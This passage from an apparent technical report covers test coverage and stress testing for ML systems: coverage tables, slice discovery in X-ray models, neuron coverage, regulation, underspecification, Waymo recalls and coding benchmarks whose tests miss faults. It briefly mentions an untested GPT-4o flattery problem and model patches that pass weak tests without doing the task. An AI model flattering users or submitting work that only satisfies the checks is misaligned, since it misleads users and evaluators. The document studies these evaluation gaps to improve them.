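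A test set built for coverage also gives a misleading average failure rate. Three of the nine drives are on flooded roads, but very few real journeys are. *Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems* (2024) found that test sets chosen to cover pairs, then triples, then four-way combinations resembled the training data less and less. Reviewers need one test set that matches normal use, to estimate how often the model fails, and another that covers the table, to find out where it fails. A random sample of real journeys cannot replace the second set because it can miss rare combinations. If one journey in 200,000 includes a fast flooded road, a sample of 100,000 journeys has about a 61% chance of containing none.

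It also helps to compare the training data and the tests from step 3 with each other. *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* (2023) measures the difference between two data sets as the share of combinations in one that are missing from the other. If the tests contain all 37 pairs and the training data contain 36 of them, the difference is 1/37, and results on the extra pair show how the model handles a combination it was not trained on. If both lack only the fast flooded road, the difference is zero, even though neither covers that condition. A held-out test has the same weakness, so the reviewer must compare both data sets with the operating domain before comparing them with each other.

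All of these counts cover only the factors chosen for the table. A table of road, light, weather and speed for the Uber test car in Tempe could have been full and still had no row for a person walking across the road away from a crossing. Adding a pedestrian factor to the example, with the values "no pedestrian", "at a crossing" and "elsewhere", would raise the number of pairs from 37 to 67 and the number of full combinations from 36 to 108. The number of pairs stays manageable even with many factors. Twenty factors with three values each have 1,710 pairs but about 3.5 billion full combinations. A reviewer who checks pairs can therefore include a factor that may turn out not to matter without adding much work.

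### Finding weak groups when nobody knows the factors

Sometimes a model fails because of a factor that nobody has thought of, or that nobody has recorded. Developers of medical AI report little even about obvious factors. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) cites a review which found that developers reported on age groups for fewer than 19% of the AI medical devices approved in the United States, and gave any information on race or ethnicity for fewer than 4%.

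Automatic slice discovery looks for weak groups without such labels. A slice is a group of cases with something in common. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) defines an error slice as one whose average error exceeds the model's overall average by a chosen margin and whose cases are similar enough for a person to make sense of them. Most methods use a neural network to convert each case into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar cases. They then cluster the cases by their embeddings, often using the model's predictions or errors too, and a person examines the clusters with the worst results.

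Bissoto and colleagues tried this on 223,228 chest X-rays with unusually detailed records, which covered more than 80 attributes of the patients and images. They trained a model to detect an enlarged heart and tested it on 22,281 of the images. First they compared its results across 17 groups defined by the records, such as women, patients over 60, or X-rays taken from the side. Then a clustering program sorted the same images into 15 groups, using embeddings from a separate, non-medical network along with the model's predictions. Sensitivity in the table is the share of enlarged hearts that the model found.

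| | 17 groups from the records | 15 discovered groups |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, lowest to highest | 80% to 94% | 61% to 92% |
| Sensitivity, lowest to highest | 39% to 60% | 10% to 98% |

High accuracy can hide a model's failure to detect a condition. In the group with 10% sensitivity, whose members were more often men with a high body mass index, the model missed about nine in ten enlarged hearts (with a margin of error of ten percentage points). The model's accuracy in this group was still 89%, slightly better than the 87% for all patients, because few people in the group had an enlarged heart.

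The comparison in the table somewhat overstates how well slice discovery works, because part of the extra spread in sensitivity comes from how the program formed the groups. It used the model's predictions to form them, and the patients in the group with 61% accuracy mainly had a positive prediction in common. The model labelled almost every heart in that group enlarged, which gave a sensitivity of 98% but cleared only 2% of the healthy patients. When any model's cases are sorted by its answers, the positive group contains all the illness it found and none of the healthy patients it cleared, however good the model is. The low accuracy is still informative, since it means that nearly four in ten of these patients got a false alarm.

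The records explained many of the groups but not all. The angle of the X-ray and the presence of tubes or other devices mattered more than most patient characteristics. Pacemakers were a defining feature of one of the worst groups, although only 200 test images were labelled for them. A reviewer can then add pacemakers to the factor table. Two other groups both contained many patients with support devices, but the model's sensitivity differed between them by 24 percentage points, and the records did not explain why.

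A program that compares many groups will always find a worst one, even if the model is equally good everywhere. Suppose a model is wrong 20% of the time in every group, and a reviewer checks 20 groups of 50 cases. By chance alone, the worst group will have a measured error rate of about 31% on average. Reviewers therefore need to check any group found this way on new cases.

Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026) turn this check into a procedure in *Measurement Under Selection*. They split the test questions in two and use the first half to find properties associated with errors. They shuffle each property's labels among the questions many times to see how large a difference in error rate can arise by chance. A property with a larger difference than its shuffled versions must then show a difference of at least ten percentage points, in the same direction, in the second half.

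In a trial with a known weakness, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to find codes in linked tables, and some questions needed a longer chain of lookups. The longer chains raised the error rate by 67 percentage points in the half of the data that revealed the weakness and by 48 points in the other half, so the weakness was real but smaller than it first appeared. On samples from two public benchmarks, a slice-search program found groups with high error rates, but none of the properties that Repantis and colleagues tested passed the first stage of the procedure. These results don't rule out weaknesses, because the samples had only 150 and 115 questions. In simulations of that size, the procedure detected a true difference of 15 points less than 10% of the time. It detected differences in about 80% of simulations only when they were at least 36 points.

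Slice discovery methods differ widely in how often they find real weaknesses. Konforti and colleagues tested them on four sets of images with known weak groups, such as land birds photographed over water. For each group, they took the discovered slice that matched it best and checked how many of the slice's ten most typical images belonged to the group. With ordinary networks, the five older methods scored between 0% and 75%, depending on the method and the images. Their own method, CB-SLICE, scored between 78% and 100%, but it works only with models that first predict named concepts, such as "water background", and then base the answer on them. Someone has to supply those concepts, so the method is much better at finding combinations of known factors that the model handles badly than at finding an unknown factor.

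An embedding can also leave out the cause of the failure. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) argues that training teaches networks to ignore variations that don't matter for their task, such as small differences between scanners, so clustering on their embeddings may not separate the affected images. Bissoto and colleagues did find strong effects from how staff took the X-rays, perhaps because the angle changes the whole picture and because their embeddings came from a different network. The method could still miss subtler effects.

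Slice discovery also can't find a group with no cases, because it only sorts the cases in the data. DataEval, a tool for checking image data, looks for empty regions instead. It divides the embedding space into boxes by cutting the range of each dimension into intervals, then reports the centre of each box that contains no images. The tool's documentation, *Completeness*, leaves the user to judge whether a gap matters, and gives flying cars as an example of a harmless one. It also states that a higher share of empty boxes means more complete data, which must be a mistake, because an empty box marks a missing combination. The boxes are based on the variation already in the images, so they can suggest new combinations of what is there but are unlikely to suggest a condition that no image contains.

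### Neuron coverage

Another line of work avoids choosing factors by looking inside the network. Programmers have long measured what share of a program's code their tests run. This says little about a neural network, which runs the same code for almost any input. *DeepXplore* (2017) proposed counting neurons instead, the small units whose outputs the network combines:

neuron coverage = neurons whose output exceeds a threshold for at least one test / all neurons.

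The idea was that activating more neurons tests more of what the network can do. The standard 10,000 test images activated 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the neurons in three networks that read handwritten digits, which suggested that much of each network was left untested.

Researchers soon found problems with neuron coverage. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs activated nearly all of a network's neurons, and reports finding further failures after coverage had reached 100%. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020), Harel-Canada and colleagues generated test sets to raise coverage and found that higher coverage went with fewer detected defects, less natural inputs and a bias towards certain answers. This is evidence against using neuron coverage as a target for generating tests, but weaker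 evidence against using it to describe existing tests.

Researchers have responded mostly by inventing better coverage measures. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) lists more than a dozen, which track things like the range of each neuron's output, unusually high or low outputs, and neurons that are active together.

*Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested the original coverage measure and several successors on language models, including BERT, T5 and Llama-2. The researchers started with 5,000 inputs that a model classified correctly. They then compared the effect of adding slightly altered copies that made the model fail, for example by changing "medicine" to "medicwne", with the effect of adding copies that had equally small changes but were still classified correctly. If coverage detected errors, the copies that made the model fail should have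 raised it much more, but the additional gain averaged only 0.32%. Nearly all the increase came from the inputs being new, whether or not the model got them wrong.

Some results differed from that average. With the original measure at its highest threshold, the failures raised coverage of one class of models by 4.1 percentage points, and the harmless changes raised it by 1.9. But these figures are hard to interpret because coverage depends on the threshold, and nothing about the task determines which threshold is right. The same inputs covered 97% of Llama-2's neurons at a threshold of 0.25 and 37% at 0.75.

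The coverage measures were better at recognising variety. Ren and colleagues found that coverage rose as the inputs became more diverse in 26 of 33 settings for one kind of diversity and 30 of 33 for another. Using coverage to guide test generation produced only slightly more inputs that the model got wrong, an improvement of about 3% to 5%. They conclude that coverage can help assess simple diversity but is of little real help in finding errors.

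One successor, NLC, drops the threshold and measures how widely neurons' outputs vary and how they vary together. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) show in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* that adding tests can lower this measure. For a single neuron, the measure is the variance of its outputs, which is 100 if two tests produce +10 and −10. Adding two tests that produce +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5. NLC's inventors proposed ignoring any test that lowers the measure, but the result then depends on the order of the tests. The same four tests give 62.5 if the +5 and −5 tests come first, but 100 if they come last, because they are then ignored. In experiments on real networks, changing the order altered coverage by up to 10.42%. NLC also has no maximum, so testers can't use it to decide when to stop.

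Neuron coverage is a rough measure of how varied a test set is. It is of little use for deciding whether the tests cover a model's conditions of use, because an active neuron does not correspond to any condition in the specification. For example, a test set with no flooded roads could still activate every neuron.

### What the law and regulators require

Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act requires the data used to train, validate and test high-risk AI systems to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and "complete in view of the intended purpose". The data must also reflect the places and settings where people will use the system, and developers must identify gaps and work out how to address them.

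The EU has postponed these duties. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law covers (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, July 2026).

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is writing aviation rules to match the part of the Act that contains Article 10. It published a first proposal in November 2025 and gave the public three months to comment (AIN, *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, 2025). In a 2026 paper, EASA says it expects developers to show that a system works safely within its declared operational domain, and to control how they collect, select and label data, as well as the data's quality and representativeness.

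EASA's approach is close to the procedure above. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) explains that developers must define the operating conditions for the machine-learning part of a system, and that this definition must provide "a framework for the selection, collection, and preparation of the data". EASA's *MLEAP Final Report* describes a two-year research project whose first task was to study the completeness and representativeness of data and the handling of unusual cases.

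Completeness and representativeness are different properties, and a developer will probably need different data to show each, as with the two test sets above.

Neither the Act nor EASA's guidance specifies what level of coverage counts as complete. They do not settle which factors belong in the table, whether the data must include pairs and triples of values as well as single values, or how many examples each combination needs. *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI-Based Applications Compatible to Future EASA Regulations* (2025) notes that EASA requires the description of the operating domain to have certain properties but gives developers no guidance on its format or how to produce it. Some of this vagueness is sensible, because a figure that suits a hiring tool would be meaningless for an aircraft. But two developers could both claim complete data after doing very different amounts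 of work, so assessors should ask for the table, a list of missing combinations and the reasons for accepting them.

The AI Act also ties completeness to the provider's stated purpose. A company that sells a tool "to predict medical costs" could have complete data for that purpose, even if hospitals use the tool to decide which patients need help.

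## How models fail at the edges of their domain, and the tests that reveal it

A table of conditions shows where a model has too few examples, but not what the model will do there. Finding out requires a stress test, which runs the model in conditions that differ from its training data in a known way.

### Why equally accurate models can behave differently

Models with equal held-out scores can behave differently on other kinds of data, a problem called underspecification. It arises because training is a search through a huge number of possible models, many of which fit the data about equally well. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) found it in models for images, language and medical records.

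One of their illustrations is a simple model of an epidemic. At the start, each infected person infects β others a day and stays infectious for *D* days on average. While almost everyone can still catch the disease, infections grow at a daily rate of β − 1/*D*. Case counts from the first weeks reveal only this difference, so very different values of β and *D* fit them equally well. The peak of the epidemic depends instead on *R* = β*D*, the number of people each early case infects:

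share of the population infected at the peak = 1 − (1 + ln *R*) / *R*.

Here are two invented diseases with the same early growth.

| β | *D* | Early growth per day | *R* | Infected at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 10 days | 0.2 | 3 | 30% |
| 0.7 | 2 days | 0.2 | 1.4 | 4.5% |

Both forecasts would score the same when tested on held-out days from the first weeks, although one predicts a peak more than six times as high as the other. Doctors could choose between them by finding out how long patients stay infectious, which the case counts don't show.

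The asthma error in the pneumonia models came from a pattern in the records, so retraining would have reproduced it. D'Amour and colleagues call this a structural failure. In an underspecified problem, by contrast, the data do not favour the faulty model over a sound one, and chance differences in training determine which one the developer gets.

### Retraining with different seeds

A neural network usually starts training with random internal values and sees its examples in a random order. A number called the seed fixes these random choices. The choice of seed is arbitrary, so if changing it changes how a model behaves, the training data did not determine that behaviour.

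D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, then a standard image classifier, on ImageNet's labelled photographs, changing only the random seed. They tested every copy on ordinary held-out photographs, on artificially damaged versions of those photographs, and on ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual settings.

| Test | Average accuracy | Standard deviation across the 50 models |
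|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Too bright | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 points |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
| Blurred by motion | 10.0% | 0.7 points |
| Low contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |

The models scored almost the same on ordinary photographs, but their scores varied more than 20 times as much on pixelated ones. The test has 50,000 photographs, so chance would account for a standard deviation of only about 0.2 points. The researchers also found no clear relationship between a model's ordinary score and its score on damaged images, so a developer could not have used the ordinary test to pick the most robust copy.

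A larger model, first trained on about 300 million other images, did much better on average, scoring 86.2% on ordinary photographs and 46.2% on low-contrast ones. But its accuracy on low-contrast images was still unpredictable. Across 30 copies of the model, the standard deviation was 1.9 points on those images, compared with 0.1 on ordinary ones.

The experiment is weaker evidence about why the models failed. All 50 copies of ResNet-50 did badly on pixelated images, and if their scores followed a normal distribution, the best would have reached only about 25%. All the copies therefore shared most of the drop in their scores, and no choice of seed would have prevented it. D'Amour and colleagues argue that varying only the seed understates the problem, because developers make many other arbitrary choices during training. That is plausible, but an experiment that changes only the seed does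 not test it.

The researchers tested a model that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. They made ten copies that differed only in their random starting values for the last stage of training. The copies' scores varied more on 287 images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on 3,712 ordinary test images, and a difference this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time (*p* = 0.007). When the researchers compared two copies more closely, the predicted risks matched the real rates of disease about equally well on the four familiar types of camera but not on the new type, so a clinic with the new camera could have received a better or worse model by chance.

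These results are old and don't predict how much the copies of a current model would vary, so a reviewer has to measure that for each model.

### How to run the test

1. Choose stress tests from the specification and the table of conditions, and decide in advance what counts as a failure. A test can compare groups of cases, such as patients with different skin types. It can use data from changed conditions, such as a new camera. It can also change one detail of a case that should make little difference to the answer. For example, D'Amour and colleagues shifted the times in hospital records and found that 15 models of kidney injury got worse by different amounts, although the injury is about equally common at all times of day.
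2. Retrain the model several times, changing only the seed. If full retraining costs too much, repeat the last stage. This can miss differences that arise earlier. When the researchers trained the language model BERT from scratch with five seeds, the seed for this first stage affected how strongly the finished models relied on gender stereotypes.
3. Check that the copies have nearly equal held-out scores. If they don't, the ordinary test can already tell them apart.
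4. Run every copy on every stress test. Compare the spread of scores with the spread on the held-out test and with what chance would produce in a test of that size. In a study of ten skin-disease models, accuracy varied more within some skin types than overall, but chance could easily explain this for three of the four types that the researchers checked.
5. Look at the average and the spread together, using the table below.
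6. Test the exact copy that people will use, and repeat the tests whenever someone retrains it. A result for one copy does not carry over to another, even if both came from the same code and data.

| Stress-test result | Likely explanation | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| All copies do well | Training settles this behaviour | Keep the test for later versions |
| All copies do equally badly | The objective, features or data lack something | Add what is missing, since a new seed will not help |
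| Some copies do much better than others | The data leave this behaviour open | Add data or a constraint that settles it, or select a copy that passes and test it again on new examples |

Retesting a selected copy matters because the best of 50 scores is partly luck. The stress test also covers only one weakness. D'Amour and colleagues trained 100 language models to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The models all had an ordinary accuracy between 83.4% and 84.4%, but a good result on one stress test was usually a poor predictor of results on others.

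Developers often average the predictions of several models to reduce errors. This may not help at the edges of their domain, because the average includes predictions from the models that fail there.

### A cancer model that contradicted doctors

Asking experts what a sound model would never do is another way to find behaviour that the data do not determine. Vallon, Overman and colleagues (2025), in *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*, did this with the records of 85,432 Americans who had surgery or radiation for prostate cancer. They trained a model on 68,345 of the patients to predict from 23 features who would be alive ten years after treatment. On the other 17,087, the model had an AUC of 0.77, meaning that in 77% of random pairs of one survivor and one patient who died, it gave the survivor the better chance of being alive at ten years.

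The researchers asked five clinicians how a rise in each feature should affect survival when everything else stays the same. From the answers and further discussion, the team settled on nine features for which a rise should never improve predicted survival, including age, tumour stage and PSA, a blood protein used to assess prostate cancer. To check the model, the team gave every test patient the same value of one feature, averaged the predictions, and repeated this for each possible value. As tumour stage or PSA increased, predicted survival went up and down irregularly. This happened even at values that were common in the data, so a shortage of examples could not fully explain it.

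Vallon and colleagues then retrained the model with a constraint, so that a rise in any of the nine features could not increase predicted survival. The AUC was again 0.77, so the constraint did not measurably reduce accuracy. They also trained both versions on 300 random samples at each of several sizes. The constrained version did better with 100 or 200 patients, and the two were about equal on larger samples of up to 8,000. At every size, the two versions still made different predictions for individual patients.

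D'Amour and colleagues had predicted that removing a faulty behaviour should not reduce accuracy if the data do not favour that behaviour. Reviewers can therefore check a model by imposing a rule that experts believe in and seeing whether the held-out score falls. Performance fell when Vallon and colleagues imposed rules that contradicted clinical knowledge. But a correct rule can also lower the score. In the pneumonia records, a rule that asthma raises the risk of death would have made predictions worse. A lower score shows that the data conflict with the experts' rule, and someone then has to find out why.

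The study's test patients came from the same database as its training patients, so it does not show that the constrained model would do better in another hospital or with present-day treatment. Some of the irregular curves may describe patients who cannot exist, because the check changed the tumour's stage without updating the cancer's overall stage, which depends on it. The constraints fix only the direction of each effect, so a model that satisfied all nine could still greatly underestimate the danger of an advanced tumour.

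Doctors may not spot such problems when they review one patient at a time. Six clinicians compared explanations of the two models' predictions for 216 patients, without knowing how the models differed. They were more likely to choose the constrained model when the explanations differed a lot.

### Four robotaxi failures

Waymo runs driverless taxis in American cities. Its cars had driven more than 100 million miles by July 2025, so its remaining failures tend to involve uncommon conditions. American law requires companies to report safety defects to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), and in its reports Waymo explains what went wrong in three cases. Each led to a recall, but no car had to go back to a garage, because Waymo owns the fleet and can change the software or restrict where the cars drive.

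#### School buses

All 50 states require drivers to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. Waymo had also programmed its cars not to obstruct priority vehicles, a group that includes school buses. Both rules are sensible, but a car that has stopped for a school bus may also be in its way, and the cars' programming did not set which rule took priority.

Waymo described the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which covers 3,067 vehicles. Cars that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus sometimes drove on while its lights were still flashing, because the software calculated that they were obstructing the bus or another priority vehicle. The rule about obstructing other vehicles had not caused this before a software release of 20 August 2025, which changed how the software predicted what other road users were about to do.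 The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September.

The change exposed an existing conflict, much as OpenAI's GPT-4o update combined changes that had each looked harmless. Tests of the earlier software could have shown cars waiting correctly at every bus, but those results would have become invalid in September. The case resembles underspecification because a seemingly unrelated change altered behaviour in a rare situation, but the report doesn't include the test scores needed to establish this.

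Waymo noticed the first known case on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then passed it. Its engineers found the cause in October. Between 5 and 17 November, the company installed new software that prioritizes staying stopped for the bus. It told NHTSA that the fault was connected with 12 police citations and no collisions.

The violations continued. Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving* (2025) quotes the police chief of the Austin school district as saying that a Waymo car passed a bus on 1 December after the bus's lights had been flashing for nearly a minute. The district had already asked Waymo to keep its cars off the roads while pupils were getting on and off buses, but the company refused, according to the district's account in CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around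 stopped school buses* (2025). Narrowing the cars' domain to exclude those times would have protected the children while the company checked its new software.

An incident in Austin on 12 January 2026 had a different cause. According to a preliminary account in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a car stopped correctly for a bus and sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past, as did five other vehicles. Correcting the priority of the rules could not have prevented this.

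In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ26006, to find out whether the fix had worked. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) puts the number of vehicles at 2,895 and reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

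Both statements can be true. The faulty software was in wide use for about two months before the fix was complete, and the query came almost a year afterwards, so most incidents could have happened after the fix even if they had become much rarer. But if they stopped in March, as Waymo's reply suggests, then most of them happened in the roughly four months after the fix. The weekly number would then have fallen by no more than about half, and later changes must have stopped the remaining incidents. The lack of citations is also weaker evidence than it seems, because schools close for the summer and police can only cite a car if someone records the incident. The most useful figure would be the share of encounters with stopped buses in which a car drove on, before and after the fix.

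#### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove in. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which covers 3,791 vehicles, Waymo describes the defect as slowing without stopping on faster roads. The car would have passed a test that checked only whether the software could detect water, because the failure was in how it responded. The affected software dates back to March 2022, so the defect may have existed for four years.

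Waymo narrowed the operating domain on the same day as an interim remedy. It changed the cars' maps and added weather restrictions to keep them off fast roads that were likely to flood. The company was still working on a final remedy when it filed the report in May.

A weather restriction works only if someone knows about the weather in time. Later that month, a storm in Atlanta flooded streets before the official flood warning arrived. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026) describes a ride in which a newspaper employee's robotaxi got stuck in water three times. It drove into one flooded road at normal speed. Under a bridge, other cars were getting through in the left lane, but her car took the right lane, where the water was deeper. Waymo said official warnings were only one of the signals it used. It did not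 answer the newspaper's question about floods not caused by weather, such as those from a burst water main.

So the restrictions left the cars dependent on the response that had failed in April. In November 2026, several cars got stuck on flooded streets in San Francisco, and Waymo suspended its service there during the storm (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*).

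#### Freeway construction

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which covers 3,871 vehicles, describes two omissions. In some cases the software failed to recognise a construction zone. In others it ranked the zone below other freeway hazards and drove into the zone to avoid them.

On 11 and 19 April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars detected and responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into active work lanes, and Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day. In June it installed software that recognises construction zones better, gives them higher priority and slows the car when it may be inside one. It also changed its procedures so that staff could do more to identify planned roadworks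 and help cars that had entered them. Cars began returning to freeways on 25 June.

On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered another closed construction zone near Burlingame, California. The next day, a car in San Francisco tried to pass police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety" (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, 2026). The ban will last until Waymo shows it has corrected the problem. Waymo also restricted freeway driving in its other markets.

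The incident with the police suggests that the June repair was narrow. Waymo's report said the new software responded better to emergency vehicles when the car detected that it might be in a construction zone, but the police in November were slowing ordinary traffic. A fix for one version of a problem can leave a closely related version unfixed, and a test that only replays the original failure will not reveal this.

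#### The San Francisco blackout

A power cut in December 2025 put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a junction with dead lights as a four-way stop, and Waymo said in a post about the outage that they crossed more than 7,000 dead signals that day. But the cars sometimes sent a request to a remote assistant to confirm that it was safe to go, and so many did this at once that the requests piled up. Some cars waited in the road and added to the congestion.

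The fleet didn't have enough human help for all its cars, and a test of one car at one dead signal would not have shown this. In a hypothetical fleet, 30 assistants each answer two requests a minute, so they can handle 60. On a normal day, 20 requests arrive each minute and nobody waits long. In a blackout, 90 arrive each minute, and the queue grows by 30 a minute. After 20 minutes, 600 cars are waiting, and the next car to ask will wait at its junction for ten minutes, even though every car is behaving as its designers intended.

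Waymo said the confirmation requests dated from its early, smaller operation. It planned to revise its emergency procedures and give the cars information about power cuts so that they would ask for confirmation less often. Fewer requests would shorten the queue but also remove a human check. The wrong answer the car in Austin received shows that this check was not fully reliable either.

### Waymo's overall safety record

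Waymo usually answers criticism by pointing to its crash record, which looks good. The company claims 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers and 82% fewer crashes that cause injuries, according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026).

Journalists' analyses, which are not peer-reviewed, give some support to the company's figures. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) reports that independent analyses by the news site Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI back the claim that the cars are safer than human drivers. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) includes the newspaper's own analysis of federal data, which found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles is falling, although its accidents in Los Angeles tripled in 2025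 as the fleet grew. That analysis compares Waymo with its own past, not with human drivers.

A good crash record does not show that the cars can handle school buses or roadworks. Waymo reported no collisions from the school-bus fault or from the construction-zone incidents of November 2026, so a crash count would not include them. Such incidents are also rare relative to the distance the cars cover. In late 2025 the fleet was driving about 2 million miles a week, so the 12 citations in Waymo's report work out to roughly one for every 1.2 million miles. An average over all those miles would hardly change even if the cars mishandled every stopped school bus, though those mistakes could injure children crossing the road.

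The safety record matters when deciding what to do about a fault. If the cars are safer than human drivers overall, taking all of them off the road because of a fault around school buses could lead to more injuries. Keeping them away from bus stops for a few hours a day would give up much less of the safety benefit.

### Tests for each kind of omission

The four cases call for different tests, and recording more ordinary miles is an inefficient substitute for any of them.

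| What was missing | Where it showed | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| An order of priority between rules | School buses; some construction zones | List the rules that can apply at the same time, stage each conflict and check which rule wins |
| An adequate response | Flooded roads | For every hazard the system can detect, check what it does next at each range of speeds |
| Recognition of a condition | Closed ramps and lanes | Vary the signs, cones, light and road layout |
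| Enough reliable human help | The blackout; the Austin bus in January 2026 | Have many cars ask at once, then measure the waiting times and the share of wrong answers |

Checking pairs of conditions helps find conflicts between rules, as long as the table lists the situations that trigger each rule. A table of weather and road types would have missed the fatal combination, but adding rows for "stopped school bus" and "car is blocking a priority vehicle" would have put it on the list.

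After a repair, the test team should keep some variations of the failure hidden from the engineers. The engineers will almost certainly make the software pass the cases they have seen, so only unfamiliar cases can show whether the repair works more widely. For construction zones, the hidden cases might include a lane closed by a police car instead of cones, or a closure that starts while the taxi is already on the freeway.

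The team also needs to rerun every test for each release, including tests that seem unrelated to the change. Waymo's August 2025 release changed predictions about other road users, and someone who retested only those predictions would have had little reason to test the car with a school bus.

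## Checking whether tests of language models and agents cover the task

A robotaxi's makers can write down its operating domain and divide it into factors. A general-purpose language model has no single domain, so developers rely on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with an agreed way of scoring the answers. They use the benchmark as a substitute for the problem, and anything it leaves out has no effect on the score. OpenAI's release tests for the GPT-4o update, for example, did not check for flattery.

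A benchmark's tests may omit something the task needs, which lets wrong answers pass and makes the score too high. Right answers may also fail because the tests require something the task description leaves out, making the score too low. AM-Bench deliberately marked agents down for breaking rules it had withheld, but other benchmarks test unstated requirements by accident. A benchmark can have both faults.

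Most of the evidence comes from programming, where anyone can rerun an answer. In SWE-bench, a family of coding benchmarks, each task comes from a real open-source project. A model receives the project's code and a description of a bug or missing feature, then changes the code. The benchmark then runs tests that the project's developers wrote for their own solution. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 tasks that passed screening by 93 professional developers, and SWE-bench Pro contains tasks that require larger changes.

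### Tests that check too little

One task in SWE-bench Pro is to change Navidrome, a music server, so that it keeps track of each album's image files. The change must add a database column for the images' locations and trigger a full rescan of the music library. The task requires six behaviours, but its only test covers one of them, by checking that the program finds a file called cover.jpg in a folder. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a change that passed this test but never creates the column, so the program has nowhere to store what it finds. Some of Navidrome's older tests fail on this change because the column is missing, but the benchmark doesn't run them.

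Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TESTJACK*, describe this case and the system that found it. TestJack searches for wrong answers among those a benchmark has accepted. It needs a reference solution, which coding benchmarks usually have. Let *T* be the behaviour that the official tests check, *P* the behaviour that the task requires, and *R* everything the reference solution does. TestJack assumes that *P* contains all of *T*, and that *R* contains all of *P*. Passing the official tests shows only that an answer is right within *T*, so TestJack looks for faults in the rest of *P*. A new test counts against an answer if

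1. it checks something the task requires,
2. the reference solution passes it, and
3. the answer fails it.

If a model writing tests from the description got an expected result wrong, only the second condition would expose the mistake. Without the first condition, a test could reject an answer for differing from the reference on a point the task left open. An earlier tool compared answers with the reference in this way, and reviewers could confirm errors in only 28.6% of the answers that differed.

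An agent running GPT-5.5 splits the task description into separate requirements and marks the ones that the official tests cover. It then looks for parts of the answer that those tests never run, and for code that handles only the tested cases. For each suspected fault, it writes a test and runs it on both the answer and the reference. A second agent rejects tests that require more than the description does.

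Yao and colleagues ran TestJack on 4,487 accepted answers from recent Claude, GPT and Gemini models.

| Benchmark | Accepted answers | Share that failed a new test | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | 2,848 | 43.5% | 45.7% | 25.8% |
| SkillsBench | 55 | 18.2% | 64.7% | 52.9% |
| SWE-Marathon | 28 | 53.6% | 35.4% | 16.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 805 | 7.6% | 80.5% | 74.4% |
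| SWE-bench Pro | 751 | 29.2% | 51.4% | 36.4% |
| All | 4,487 | 34.4% | 50.6% | 33.2% |

DeepSWE uses tests written from scratch to avoid the weaknesses of tests borrowed from projects, yet more than two in five of the answers DeepSWE accepted failed a new test. This doesn't show that borrowed tests are better, because the answers for the two SWE-bench sets all came from GPT-5.6 Sol, while those for the other benchmarks came from several models. The SWE-Marathon figure also rests on only two tasks. Language models wrote the new tests and judged whether they were fair, so some of the rejected answers may be correct.

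Some of the gaps are missing combinations, like the fast flooded road in the table of driving conditions. One DeepSWE task asks for a new way to store cookies, the small pieces of data that websites leave with a browser or program. The official tests import ordinary cookies from an older store and separately check that the program won't send a "secure" cookie over an unencrypted connection. No test imports a secure cookie, so the tests didn't catch that one answer dropped the "secure" mark from every secure cookie it imported.

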